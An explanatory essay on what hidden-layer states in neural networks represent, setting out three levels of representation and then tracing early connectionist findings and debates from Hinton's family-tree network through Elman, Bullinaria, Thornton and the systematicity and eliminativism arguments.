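# How deep learning changed the questions asked about representations inside neural networks

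## Hidden layers and what it means for them to represent something

An artificial neural network is a computing system, loosely inspired by the brain, that learns a task from examples. It turns input numbers into output numbers through one or more hidden layers. Training determines the states of these layers, which nobody specifies in advance, so researchers have asked since the 1980s what, if anything, those states represent. The networks of that time were small, and psychologists and computer scientists built many of them to test theories of the mind. Since about 2012, when networks with many hidden layers became practical to train, the purpose of the question has changed. These networks often work very well, and people want to know what they have learned.

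A network consists of units, each of which holds a single number, its activation value. A connection from one unit to another has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly the first affects the second. To compute its value, a hidden unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, usually with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, max(0, z), turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For any one input, the state of a hidden layer is a list of numbers, one per unit, called the layer's activation vector.

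What a network can do depends mostly on its weights, and training is the search for good ones. In the most widely used method, backpropagation, the weights start at random values. The training program presents an example, such as a photograph of a face, and compares the network's output with the desired output. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. The method gets its name from calculating each weight's share of the error by working backwards from the output. After many rounds, the network may also do well on faces that were not in the training examples. The examples specify the desired output but not what the hidden units should do, so researchers have to investigate what those units do.

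Networks of the 1980s and early 1990s typically had one or two hidden layers, and people now call such networks shallow. Deep networks have from five to several hundred, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. Their later layers can work on patterns that earlier layers have picked out.

### Three senses of "representation"

Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine learning researchers use "representation" more or less as a synonym for "intermediate result", so any activation vector counts as one. Many philosophers think this usage is too thin to explain anything. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) repeats William Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

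Brain researchers also seem unsure what counts as representing something. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, giving them descriptions of brain activity recordings. The neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that a brain area "responds to" faces, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it "represents" them. Favela and Machery suspect that the concept of representation is imprecise enough to need reform or even elimination. Richmond (2023), in a commentary under the same title, replied that this conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work.

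Perhaps the researchers were unsure because the word "representation" has several legitimate uses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) suggests this. The paper, by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, including Richmond, sorts the uses into three levels: a state may carry information, carry it in a usable form, or carry information that the system actually uses.

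A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and the property of interest is whether exactly one of them is on. Suppose first that the hidden layer copies the inputs, so its activation vector is (a, b).

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, which means that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about that thing. By this standard, the vector (a, b) fully represents whether exactly one input is on, since anyone who sees its value, such as (1, 0), can tell. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) defines two ratios that quantify this kind of representation. Let I(s;r) be the information that a property s and a state r share, and let H(s) and H(r) be the total uncertainty about each. Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), and specificity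 is I(s;r)/H(r). If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the property has one bit of uncertainty and the vector removes all of it, so sensitivity is 1. The vector itself has two bits of uncertainty, so specificity is 1/2, because the vector also carries information that is irrelevant to the property, such as which input is on.

Level 1 is convenient because it lets researchers compare hidden layers mathematically without first agreeing on what a representation is. But its standard for what counts as represented is very loose. By this standard, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once. Causes and effects also represent each other, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

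The vector (a, b) also has a defect that Level 1 does not cover. The usual test of whether information is in a usable form is a linear readout, which multiplies each unit's value by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total exceeds a cut-off. This is roughly what a unit in the next layer can do in one step. No linear readout of (a, b) gets "exactly one is on" right in more than three of the four cases. If the weights are u and v and the cut-off is t, the cases (1, 0) and (0, 1) must land above the cut-off, so u and v each exceed t, and u + v exceeds 2t. The cases (0, 0) and (1, 1) must not land above it, so t is at least 0 and u + v is at most t, which is at most 2t. These requirements contradict each other. Adding a and b and using a cut-off of one half gets every case right except (1, 1).

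Now add a third hidden unit with the value max(0, a + b − 1).

| a | b | Third unit | a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1) | Exactly one on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The readout in the fourth column is linear in the three units, and it is always correct. Yet the third unit adds no information, since its value follows from a and b. Processing can preserve or destroy information about an input but never create it, so at Level 1 it is somewhat unclear what a network's many layers are for. Their purpose is clear at Level 2, where a representation must carry information that is relevant to some goal, in a usable form, or both, because layers can change the form of the information. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object,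 but a simple decoder could not extract it until later stages of the visual system had reformatted it.

Whether information is usable depends on what is reading it. An encrypted file's contents are usable only by someone with the key, and using a linear readout assumes something about what the rest of the system can do. Whether information is useful depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat reach the food, but it can help if the rat tries to climb out. So findings at Level 2 depend partly on the decoder and task the researcher chooses.

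And usable information may go unused. Suppose the output of the three-unit network has weight 1 on a and weight 0 on the other two units, so that it simply repeats a. "Exactly one is on" is still there in the hidden layer, and a linear readout still recovers it perfectly. But set the third unit by hand from 1 to 0 on the input (1, 1), and the output does not change. Now suppose instead that the output weights are 1, 1 and −2. The same change moves the output from 0 to 2, from below the cut-off to above it. At Level 3, only a network of this second sort represents the property. (Researchers call a readout of this kind a probe and a change by hand an intervention, and a good deal of later work is about the gap between what the two establish.)

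Neuroscientists say that a region of the monkey's visual cortex represents the direction of motion partly because stimulating it alters the monkey's judgements of direction. Similarly, Yetman holds that a state in a language model represents something only if it plays a causal part in behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about both the streets and the ink available where it was printed. It represents only the streets, because a traveller uses only that information to choose a route.

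Level 3 also has problems. Causes are hard to establish in a brain, where an experimenter can often only stimulate or silence a whole region. Even a clear causal role may not settle what a state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a frog's visual system responds to small dark moving spots and triggers a snap of the tongue, but philosophers still argue over whether the state means "food" or "small moving thing". Level 3 also misses states that will matter only later, such as the memory of a phrase someone has memorized in a language she does not yet understand.

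Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are not a ranking, since each serves different research. That seems right but incomplete. In their informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they think about representations at a higher level than the one at which they publish, and none said the reverse. Level 3 claims evidently take more work to support. And a state that doesn't affect a network's output can't help explain why the network produced that output.

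### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. With a city map, the vehicle is the sheet of paper with lines on it and the content is the city. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for people who study the inner workings of AI models, recommends this distinction because researchers in that field use the word "feature" for both. Sometimes they mean a property of the input, such as a dog's snout, and sometimes the unit or pattern inside the network that responds to snouts. This mixes up questions about content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, with questions about vehicles, such as whether it does so with single units or with patterns across many, and in which layer.

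In the three-unit network, the vehicle for "exactly one is on" is a weighted combination of all three units, with weights 1, 1 and −2. Such a combination is a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. The third unit alone is not the vehicle, because it detects that *both* inputs are on. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would find none that is on exactly when the property holds, and might conclude that the layer does not represent it.

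For larger networks, there is no agreement on what the vehicles are. Harding takes the vehicle to be the whole set of activation vectors that a layer produces across a task's inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicholas Shea looks to how activation patterns cluster. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, says vehicles are undertheorised in neuroscience too.

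If a representation's vehicle is distinct from its content, the representation can be wrong. In an example from *What does it mean to represent?* (2022), seeing a piece of rope may activate someone's representation of a snake. Philosophers of mind agree that anything that can represent can also misrepresent. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age but cannot misrepresent it, so they are not representations in this sense. Scientists seem less committed to this idea. When Favela and Machery described a face area that responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented anything.

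At Level 1, a state represents whatever it reliably goes with, so it can hardly misrepresent anything. A brain area that responds to faces and also to face-like electrical outlets represents faces-or-outlets, and it is right both times. Nor is there an error at Level 1 when a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup on the right. Her visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone's, even though we would naturally say that her visual system has misplaced the cup.

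The same thing happens in the network with output weights 1, 1 and −2 if its third unit breaks and sticks at 0. The four inputs still produce four different activation vectors, so the layer carries exactly as much information as before. But on (1, 1) the output is now 2, and the network behaves as if only one input were on. Calling this an error requires a standard other than information. At Level 2 the standard is a task. A face area that serves to find other people fails at its task when it responds to an outlet. At Level 3 one looks for the state that had the wrong effect. Harding takes this approach and defines an incorrect representation as one that leads the rest of the system to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. For example, suppose a language model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that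 some state inside the model marks "waltzes" as a verb. This may not be true of any actual model, but the explanation makes sense only if states can be wrong.

### Two meanings of "only statistical structure"

Sceptics often say that a network has picked up only statistical structure, and some of them mean that a state merely correlates with the thing it supposedly represents. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If the experimenters use a variety in which ripe apples are red and unripe ones green, they may find a neural response that predicts ripeness very well but is actually a response to colour. With a variety that can be green when ripe, they could hold colour fixed and see that the response no longer carries information about ripeness. A correlation can also go unused, as "exactly one is on" did in the network that only repeated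 a.

Other sceptics would accept that the state is no accident and that it affects what the network does, but dispute what it is about. A language model learns from text, which has regularities of its own, such as which words tend to occur together. A state might track these and have no connection with the people and events that led someone to write the text. Yetman, who argues that representations drive at least some of what large language models do, deliberately leaves open whether the content is "merely features of text or features of the wider world".

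These complaints should be kept separate, because evidence against one may not count against the other. If an experimenter changes a state and the output changes as predicted, the state is not a mere correlate, but it could still be a record of word frequencies, which can also affect the output. Conversely, a state might track something beyond the text, such as the season in which a story takes place, and have no effect on anything. Showing that a state tracks the source of the data and not just its form requires cases where the form is a misleading guide to the source, just as a green apple's color is misleading when the apple is ripe.

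Yetman is actually arguing against a more extreme position, that language models are little more than look-up tables with some randomness added. The worry has some basis for neural networks in general, since deep networks can memorise the label of every item in a large data set even when the labels are random, and then they fail on anything new. The natural test is therefore to try a network on new cases. This is not possible for the a-and-b network, because it has only four possible inputs, and a table with four rows would behave in the same way.

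A concept has to do more than correlate with something, and usually has to meet more requirements than a representation does. Writers differ over the details, but most expect a concept to apply to very different instances, such as a cat seen from any angle or a cat heard but not seen. It should also tolerate exceptions, such as albino tigers, and combine with other concepts. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a theory of mind must explain why. Some philosophers require even more, and Baker and colleagues allow that a system could have representations at all three levels without understanding anything. The three-unit network with output weights 1, 1 and −2 flawlessly uses its information about whether exactly one input is on. But hardly anyone would say it has the concept of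 exactly one, because it can't do the same with a third input, let alone with coins or cats.

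## Small networks, 1986 to 2007: first findings and first doubts

Many early networks had no hidden units. Their input units connected directly to their output units, and the designer decided what each input unit stood for. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) wrote in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that in such a network "there is no internal representation". The coding supplied from outside has to be sufficient.

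A network without hidden units tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, which restricts what it can learn. Two inputs are similar here if many of the same units are on in both. This often helps, because it lets the network respond sensibly to new patterns. But some tasks require the same output for inputs that have nothing in common. The classic example is exclusive-or, where the network must detect whether exactly one of two input units is on. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share no active unit but need the same output. Adding one hidden unit was enough to solve this task, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had pointed out in 1969 that a large enough hidden layer can always recode the inputs to allow the right outputs. Nobody then had a good general method for learning the recoding. Some modellers instead assumed an internal representation that seemed reasonable.

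Backpropagation trains a network by adjusting its weights after each example. The weight from unit i to unit j changes by η·δ_j·o_i, where η is a small constant, o_i is the value of the sending unit and δ_j is an error signal for the receiving unit. If j is an output unit, its error signal is (t_j − o_j)·f′(net_j), where t_j is the desired value and f′(net_j) measures how strongly the unit's value responds to a small change in its total input. A hidden unit has no desired value, so its error signal is f′(net_j)·Σ_k δ_k·w_kj, where the sum adds up the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. People had worried that the weights would get stuck at a setting that no small change could improve, even though a much better one existed. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this hardly mattered in a wide variety of small tasks.

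So by 1986 researchers could train hidden units and then look at what had emerged.

### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to store items in a network is to give each one its own unit, which is called a local code. In a distributed code, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart explained why someone might choose a distributed code, even though it is more confusing, in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of a two-volume work that also contained the backpropagation paper.

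Their main reason for preferring distributed codes was generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, this changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit and leaves the gorilla unit alone, so the fact extends to gorillas only if the designer adds some extra process. With a distributed code, learning the fact changes the connections of every unit that is active for chimpanzees. Some of those units are also active for gorillas, so the fact partly carries over to them. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections from the units common to all apes change back, and liking onions ends up associated with whatever is peculiar to chimpanzees.

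The drawback is that the network keeps the fact about onions in no particular place, and each connection helps to store many facts. Attaching an arbitrary label, such as a name, is also harder with a pattern than with a single unit. Hinton and colleagues saw distributed codes as one way of implementing symbolic theories of the mind, with some useful and unexpected side effects, rather than as a rival to those theories. They also admitted that the distinction between local and distributed codes isn't sharp, because in many local schemes activity spreads from one unit to its neighbours, so thinking of one thing switches on many units anyway.

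The chimpanzee example depends on the patterns being similar in the right way. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenter had picked suitable patterns by hand, which left open whether a network could find them itself.

### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested this with two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each had twelve members over three generations, and the two trees had the same shape. The trees yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt ...", using twelve relations such as father, aunt and nephew. The network received a person and a relation and had to output everyone who completed the fact.

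Each of the 24 people and twelve relations had its own input unit. This encoding was chosen because it makes every pair of people equally similar, so the input gives no hint that Colin is English or young. The person units fed six hidden units, and the relation units fed another six. Both groups fed a middle layer of twelve, which fed six more hidden units, which fed 24 output units. The network therefore had three hidden layers, so "shallow" describes the typical network of the period but not every one.

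Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times. To inspect the weights by eye, he drew the 24 weights coming into each of the six units that coded the person, one from each person, with white for positive, black for negative and size for strength. Three of the units tracked features that the training facts never mention. One had positive weights from one nationality and negative weights from the other. Most of the other five ignored nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had nearly the same code. A second unit tracked generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third tracked which branch of the family the person belonged to.

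These properties are useful because they allow what Hinton called micro-inferences, small regularities that hold across many facts. For example, Colin is English, so his aunts are English, which leaves twelve people. He belongs to the youngest generation, so they belong to the middle one, which leaves six. Aunts are women, which leaves three, one of whom is his mother. These few steps rule out most of the wrong answers, and the same steps work for the Italians.

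None of the six units that coded the person represented that person's own sex. Hinton thought this was probably because the relation already determines the sex of the answer. Colin and his sister, for example, have the same aunts. One of the six units that coded the relation was devoted entirely to the sex of the person to be named. The hidden layer therefore encoded what helped with these twelve relations, rather than simply what is important about people. Hinton expected that a relation like "spouse" would have made it more likely to encode sex.

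The network was also tested on the four facts left out of training. Hinton trained it twice, starting from different random weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as right if the units for the correct people rose above 0.5 and all the others stayed below. Guessing would almost never achieve this, and neither would simple association between input and output, because during training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one. The network must have learned some structure beyond which names occur together.

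Still, this is a very small test, with eight answers in total. Hinton also left three of the six units unexplained. A unit's incoming weights show which people activate it, and so what it carries information about, but not how later layers use that information. All the network's information about the person has to pass through those six units, so the answers must depend on them somehow. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so a weight could stay large only if it kept reducing the error. Large nationality weights are therefore some evidence that the network used the distinction. But nobody changed the nationality unit by hand to see whether the answers switched from one family to the other.

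Hinton sidestepped questions such as whether the network had the concept of a generation. He suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that the unit means "old". Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and a code is good if its divisions make the regularities easy to state. This seems a sensible way to describe a network trained only on facts about 24 people.

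### Clusters

Reading weights by eye works for six units with labeled inputs, but it is hopeless with hundreds of units or when a unit's inputs are themselves hidden units. The next method, cluster analysis, uses activation vectors instead of weights.

The procedure begins with the researcher fixing the trained network's weights, running a set of inputs through it and saving the activation vector for each. Next, she measures the distance between every pair of vectors, usually the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching units. She then joins the two closest vectors into a cluster and keeps joining the closest pair, treating each cluster as a single item, until everything belongs to one tree. Finally, she looks for what the items on each branch have in common.

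Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg made the method well known in 1987 with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Its output was noise early in training and later resembled babbling, but by the end it read fairly well, even text it had not been trained on. The tree of its hidden states had vowels on one branch and consonants on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the network had a characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for each of the two categories, rather than a vowel unit and a consonant unit. This distributed code arose without anyone designing it.

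Jeffrey Elman got a similar result from a network trained only to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences. The network received each word as an arbitrary unit, yet in his tree, published in 1990, the words fell into nouns and verbs, the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* showed that such trees can mislead. He tried the standard methods on his own version of NETtalk, which had 300 hidden units. It learned 2,998 one-syllable words perfectly and pronounced 98.8% of a set of made-up words correctly. When he averaged the activation vectors for each of 65 letter-to-sound pairings, the tree put vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups. But the tree for single words put "give", which has a short i, with "gibe", which has a long one,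 and "pint" with "tint", whose vowels also differ. The network pronounced all four words correctly, so its hidden layer must have distinguished them in a way that the later weights could use. The tree reflected the general rule but not the exceptions, so anyone who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the network had not learned them.

Bullinaria traced the problem to the use of straight-line distance to compare hidden states. The network multiplies the hidden units by the output weights, so a small difference in the right direction can change the answer, while a large difference in another direction may have no effect. Most of the vectors in his network were also about equally far apart. In one of his trees, the average distance was 4.0 with a standard deviation of only 0.6, so there was little clustering to find.

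### Principal components

Elman had a different objection to trees. A tree shows which states are alike, but not the order in which the network passes through them as it processes a sentence, and that order matters. "Window" is always a noun, but it is the subject of "The window broke" and the object of "The boy broke the window". Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, followed the hidden state word by word to find out whether a network could keep track of such grammatical roles.

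His network had a simple form of memory. After each word, a set of context units stored a copy of the hidden layer's activations and fed it back into the hidden layer along with the next word. The hidden state therefore depended on the current word and, through the previous hidden state, on the whole sentence so far. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 23 items, including nouns, verbs, "who" and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs required an object and others could not take one, and relative clauses could contain further relative clauses.

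The network failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with 10,000 simple sentences and then raised the share of complex ones to 25%, 50% and 75%. Since the next word can't be known in advance, he measured the network's predictions against the probabilities of each word in each context. The error was 0.177 after training, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that gives every word the same activation. For example, "chases" requires an object, but the trained network did not predict a noun after "boys who Mary chases", because "boys" was already the object.

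To see how the network did this, Elman needed to look at a space with 70 dimensions, one for each hidden unit. Principal component analysis finds the direction in that space along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. To find these directions, one saves the vectors for the whole training set, calculates how each pair of units varies together, and computes the directions from the resulting table. Any hidden state then has a position along each direction, and one can plot that position after every word.

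The second direction tracked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which the network had seen before. The two paths separated after the first word, stayed apart through "who boys chase", which is the same in both sentences, and came together at the main verb, where the number of the subject stops mattering. Along two other directions, the position of a verb depended on whether it takes an object, and subject nouns lay apart from object nouns. Along the first and eleventh directions, a relative clause traced roughly the same shape as a main clause but in a different place, and a clause within that clause was displaced again. The pattern broke down after about three levels of nesting, which is about where people also have trouble, though Elman cautioned that human listeners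 need not use the same mechanism.

This is better evidence than a tree, because the subject's number is available in the hidden state for as long as the task requires it and then fades, which is hard to explain if the state has no role in the task. But the evidence is still indirect. Elman looked through many directions for ones he could interpret, and with 70 to choose from, some might look meaningful by chance. He did not shift the state along the second direction to see whether the network would then predict the wrong verb. He also found that the hidden layer distinguished some relative clauses that the task did not require it to distinguish, so not everything he could see in the plots was necessary for the task.

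Bullinaria found principal components less helpful in his reading network. The first three accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and the exceptional words still ended up in the wrong places. He then used his knowledge of which words have a short i and which have a long one to search for a direction that separated the two groups. With 160 words he found one that separated them perfectly, but he also got perfect separation when he assigned the words to two groups at random.

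A hidden layer with 300 units has enough room to separate almost any grouping of only 160 words. Even with 14,766 words and non-words, Bullinaria could still find a direction that sorted them into random groups by adjusting it step by step. He could no longer do this when the layer had just 30 units. So a researcher who finds a direction for some property in a large hidden layer may still know very little about what the network has learned, and Bullinaria recommended random groupings as a check.

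In his own network, the best solution was to use directions that the network had learned. The weights from the hidden layer to the output unit for a given sound define a direction, and a state's position along it determines how active that unit becomes. Plotted this way, "give" and "pint" were on the correct sides, though "pint" was close to the border. The direction he had found by adjustment was 63 degrees from the learned one in the 300-unit network, even though both separated the two sounds, but only 3 degrees from it in the 30-unit network. This method works only for the layer just before the output, and only when each output unit has a clear meaning.

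### Is the structure in the network or in the text?

Even if the clusters are real and the network uses them, a critic can still object that they are only statistics. Hanson and Burr (1990), in *What connectionist models learn*, claimed that the special value of these networks was that they let researchers study how learning and representation interact. In a commentary on the article, Richard Golden asked whether such models were just statistical pattern classifiers.

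Thornton stated this worry most sharply in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (1994). He began with people's hopes for cluster analysis. Theories of the mind use concepts and rules, while a network consists of weights and activation values, and the trees that cluster analysis produced seemed to connect the two. The philosopher Andy Clark had suggested that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was the closest thing a network had to a classical theory of what someone knows. People hoped that trees that already grouped words into nouns and verbs might later reveal more interesting concepts.

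Thornton then described experiments by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who used no network. They took a large amount of text from electronic discussion groups and counted which words occurred up to two places before or after each common word. They then applied cluster analysis to the counts and found groups that closely matched familiar categories of grammar and meaning. The trees resembled Elman's and were sometimes better. Finch and Chater concluded that the hidden states of networks like Elman's reflect "quite directly the statistical structure of the sequences learnt". Thornton went further, saying that the cluster analyses primarily reveal something about the training text, not the network.

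He is right that the tree alone gives no reason to credit the network with anything more than counting neighbours. If nouns and verbs occur in different places, two nouns will have similar neighbours, and anything that keeps track of neighbours will group them. But the tree is still evidence that the network picked up these statistics, since it could have missed them or picked up different ones. Neither Elman's trees nor Finch and Chater's counts could show whether the network uses these statistics.

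Some of the grouping might not require training. In a recurrent network like Elman's, the hidden state mixes the current word with the previous state, whatever the weights are. If verbs usually follow nouns, the states after different verbs will all contain some trace of a noun. When the states are averaged over many sentences, this shared trace could bring the verbs somewhat closer together, even with random weights. Drawing the same tree for the network before training would test this. Elman's 1991 paper reports the untrained network's prediction error but does not analyze its hidden states, and researchers made serious use of such baselines only later.

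The counting explanation fits some results better than others. In "boy who boys chase chases boy", the verb "chases" agrees with a noun four places earlier, too far back for Finch and Chater's counts to capture, and extra clauses can increase the distance. A network that gets this right is doing more than counting nearby words. The same is true of the family trees, where the pairings of names favour the wrong answer. One could reply that these are also statistics, only more complicated ones, and Thornton anticipated this reply. He suggested that one might find word classes by counting, replace each word with its class, count again, and repeat this through many levels. He saw no reason in principle why such statistics should not underlie all concepts.

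The objection that a network has learned "only statistics" is much weaker if every concept rests on regularities in the world, because a network that has found some regularities may be on the way to concepts. Thornton's conclusion was more optimistic than his title. Hinton had already called his network's micro-inferences statistical "laws", and compared finding the right features to a chemist finding that some substances belong together as acids. He added that a scientist would be dissatisfied with a theory made up of a very large number of such laws.

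These results could not show whether a network tracks anything outside its data. A program generated Elman's sentences from a grammar, so they described no actual boys, dogs or chasing, and the most his network could have learned was the grammar. With real text, the question would be whether a network had learned about dogs or about the word "dog", but the networks of the period were too small for researchers to make much progress on it.

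### Can a network be systematic?

Many psychologists and philosophers hoped that networks would provide a new theory of thought, usually called connectionism, to replace the classical theory that the mind manipulates symbols somewhat as a digital computer does. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionism could not explain why people who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", a feature of thought they called systematicity. On the classical theory, a thinker has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving and combines them by rules, so anyone who can form one of these thoughts has everything needed to form the other.

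Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that although a network might also handle both sentences, one could just as well train a network that handles the first and not the second. If systematicity depended on how training happened to go, it would be odd for everyone to have it.

Paul Smolensky answered by showing how a distributed code could have structure. In his method, each item and each role has its own list of numbers. To put John in the role of the one who loves, one multiplies every number in John's list by every number in the role's list. One does the same for Mary and her role, and adds the results. For example, let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the lover's role be (0.6, 0.8) and the loved one's (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the verb, the two thoughts become patterns over four units:

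| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Mary loves John | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

The information is easy to recover, even though no unit stands for John and no part of either pattern is a copy of John's list. Two sums identify who does the loving: 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2, and 0.6 times unit 3 plus 0.8 times unit 4. For the first pattern they give (1, 1), which is John, and for the second (1, −1), which is Mary. By one widely accepted test, a mind has sentence-like representations only if its states contain their parts the way a written sentence contains the word "John". Smolensky's patterns fail this test, yet they carry the same information in a usable form. David Chalmers added in 1990 that a network can process distributed codes of complex expressions correctly without first taking them apart.

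This shows that a network can have structured representations without classical symbols, but not that networks must have them, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin wanted shown. Chalmers also replied that the argument proves too much. One can build a network that imitates a conventional computer, including its symbols. If networks as such can't explain systematicity, then neither can this one, and since the brain is a network, human thought couldn't be systematic either. Other critics noted that classical systems have the same problem, since a programmer could easily write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither architecture explains systematicity by itself, and both need further assumptions about how the processing works. This looks right, and it turns the dispute into an empirical one about what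 networks do after ordinary training.

Robert Hadley made the question more precise in 1994 by distinguishing degrees of systematicity. The weakest requires only that a network handle new sequences of familiar words. Strong systematicity requires it to recognise "Mary loves John" as grammatical even if "Mary" never appeared as a subject in training. A still stronger kind requires it to interpret the sentence correctly as well. Elman had presented his results partly as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His results show sensitivity to grammatical structure in new sentences, but his test sentences put familiar nouns in familiar positions, so the results establish the weakest degree at most. Gary Marcus objected in 1998 that such networks could not extend what they had learned to new words. Several researchers reported stronger results, and Hadley disputed most of them.

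Elman's broader reply was that words might not be the building blocks of thought. His network has no representation of "boy" apart from the context in which the word appears. Each word moves the network from one state to another, much as each number in a combination moves a lock. The numbers explain why the lock is open without being parts of it. If human language works this way, the classical theory misdescribes what needs to be explained. That is a big assumption, and an artificial language of 23 items can't do much to support it.

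### Beliefs, and what representations explain

Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that people have thoughts with parts, and used this to argue against connectionism. Others used connectionism to cast doubt on ordinary ideas about thoughts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if certain connectionist models of memory are correct, beliefs do not exist.

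In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate items that can each act alone. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did. We also assume that someone can forget where the car keys are without forgetting anything else.

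To show what a different kind of memory would look like, they trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It generalised a little, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales" without training on either. No single part of the network stored the fact that dogs have fur, because each answer depended on many weights that were also used for other answers. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, with no separate part for the added fact.

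They claimed that in such a system it makes no sense to ask which stored fact led to a conclusion. If human memory works like this, Clouseau's belief about the hotel cannot have caused his inference, because nothing in his head is that belief. They compared beliefs to caloric, the fluid that people once thought was heat.

The comparison of the two networks is weaker than it looks. Backpropagation starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen statements could also end up quite different. That difference would still show that a given belief has no standard form in the weights, but not that adding one belief disturbs everything else. (Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore later raised the wider problem of how to compare the states of different networks at all.) A better objection is that a belief should be identified with a pattern of values in the hidden units rather than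 with anything in the weights. When the first network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on a pattern that no other statement produces.

Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last, while a network is in only one activation pattern at a time. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while asleep. Their critics then suggested that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so they can't act independently, and the belief about the hotel still can't act while the one about the train stays idle. This seems a good point about the four-unit network, but no one had the facts to tell whether it holds for larger ones. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that networks like theirs might have a hidden system of separate codes, and that discovering it would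 seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their opponents to find it.

Ramsey went further in 1997. He claimed that even if we can interpret a network's states as symbols, the interpretation plays no part in any legitimate explanation of the network's behaviour. On this view, once we know the weights and activation values, we can calculate what the network will do, and saying that some state represents vowels adds nothing to the calculation. Daniel Haybron replied in 2000 that even the most radical connectionist models leave plenty of room for representations that help explain behaviour.

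Ramsey's worry is fair for much of the period's evidence. NETtalk's tree shows that vowels and consonants produce different patterns, but it doesn't explain how the network pronounces anything. A list of weights doesn't explain much either. Hinton's network could answer questions about Italians after learning similar facts about the English, and knowing that it gave corresponding people nearly the same code explains this better than several hundred numbers do. This explanation would be false if the code were different, and it predicts that the network is likely to confuse corresponding people. In all four test cases that Hinton displayed, the network had a slight tendency to activate the corresponding person in the other family.

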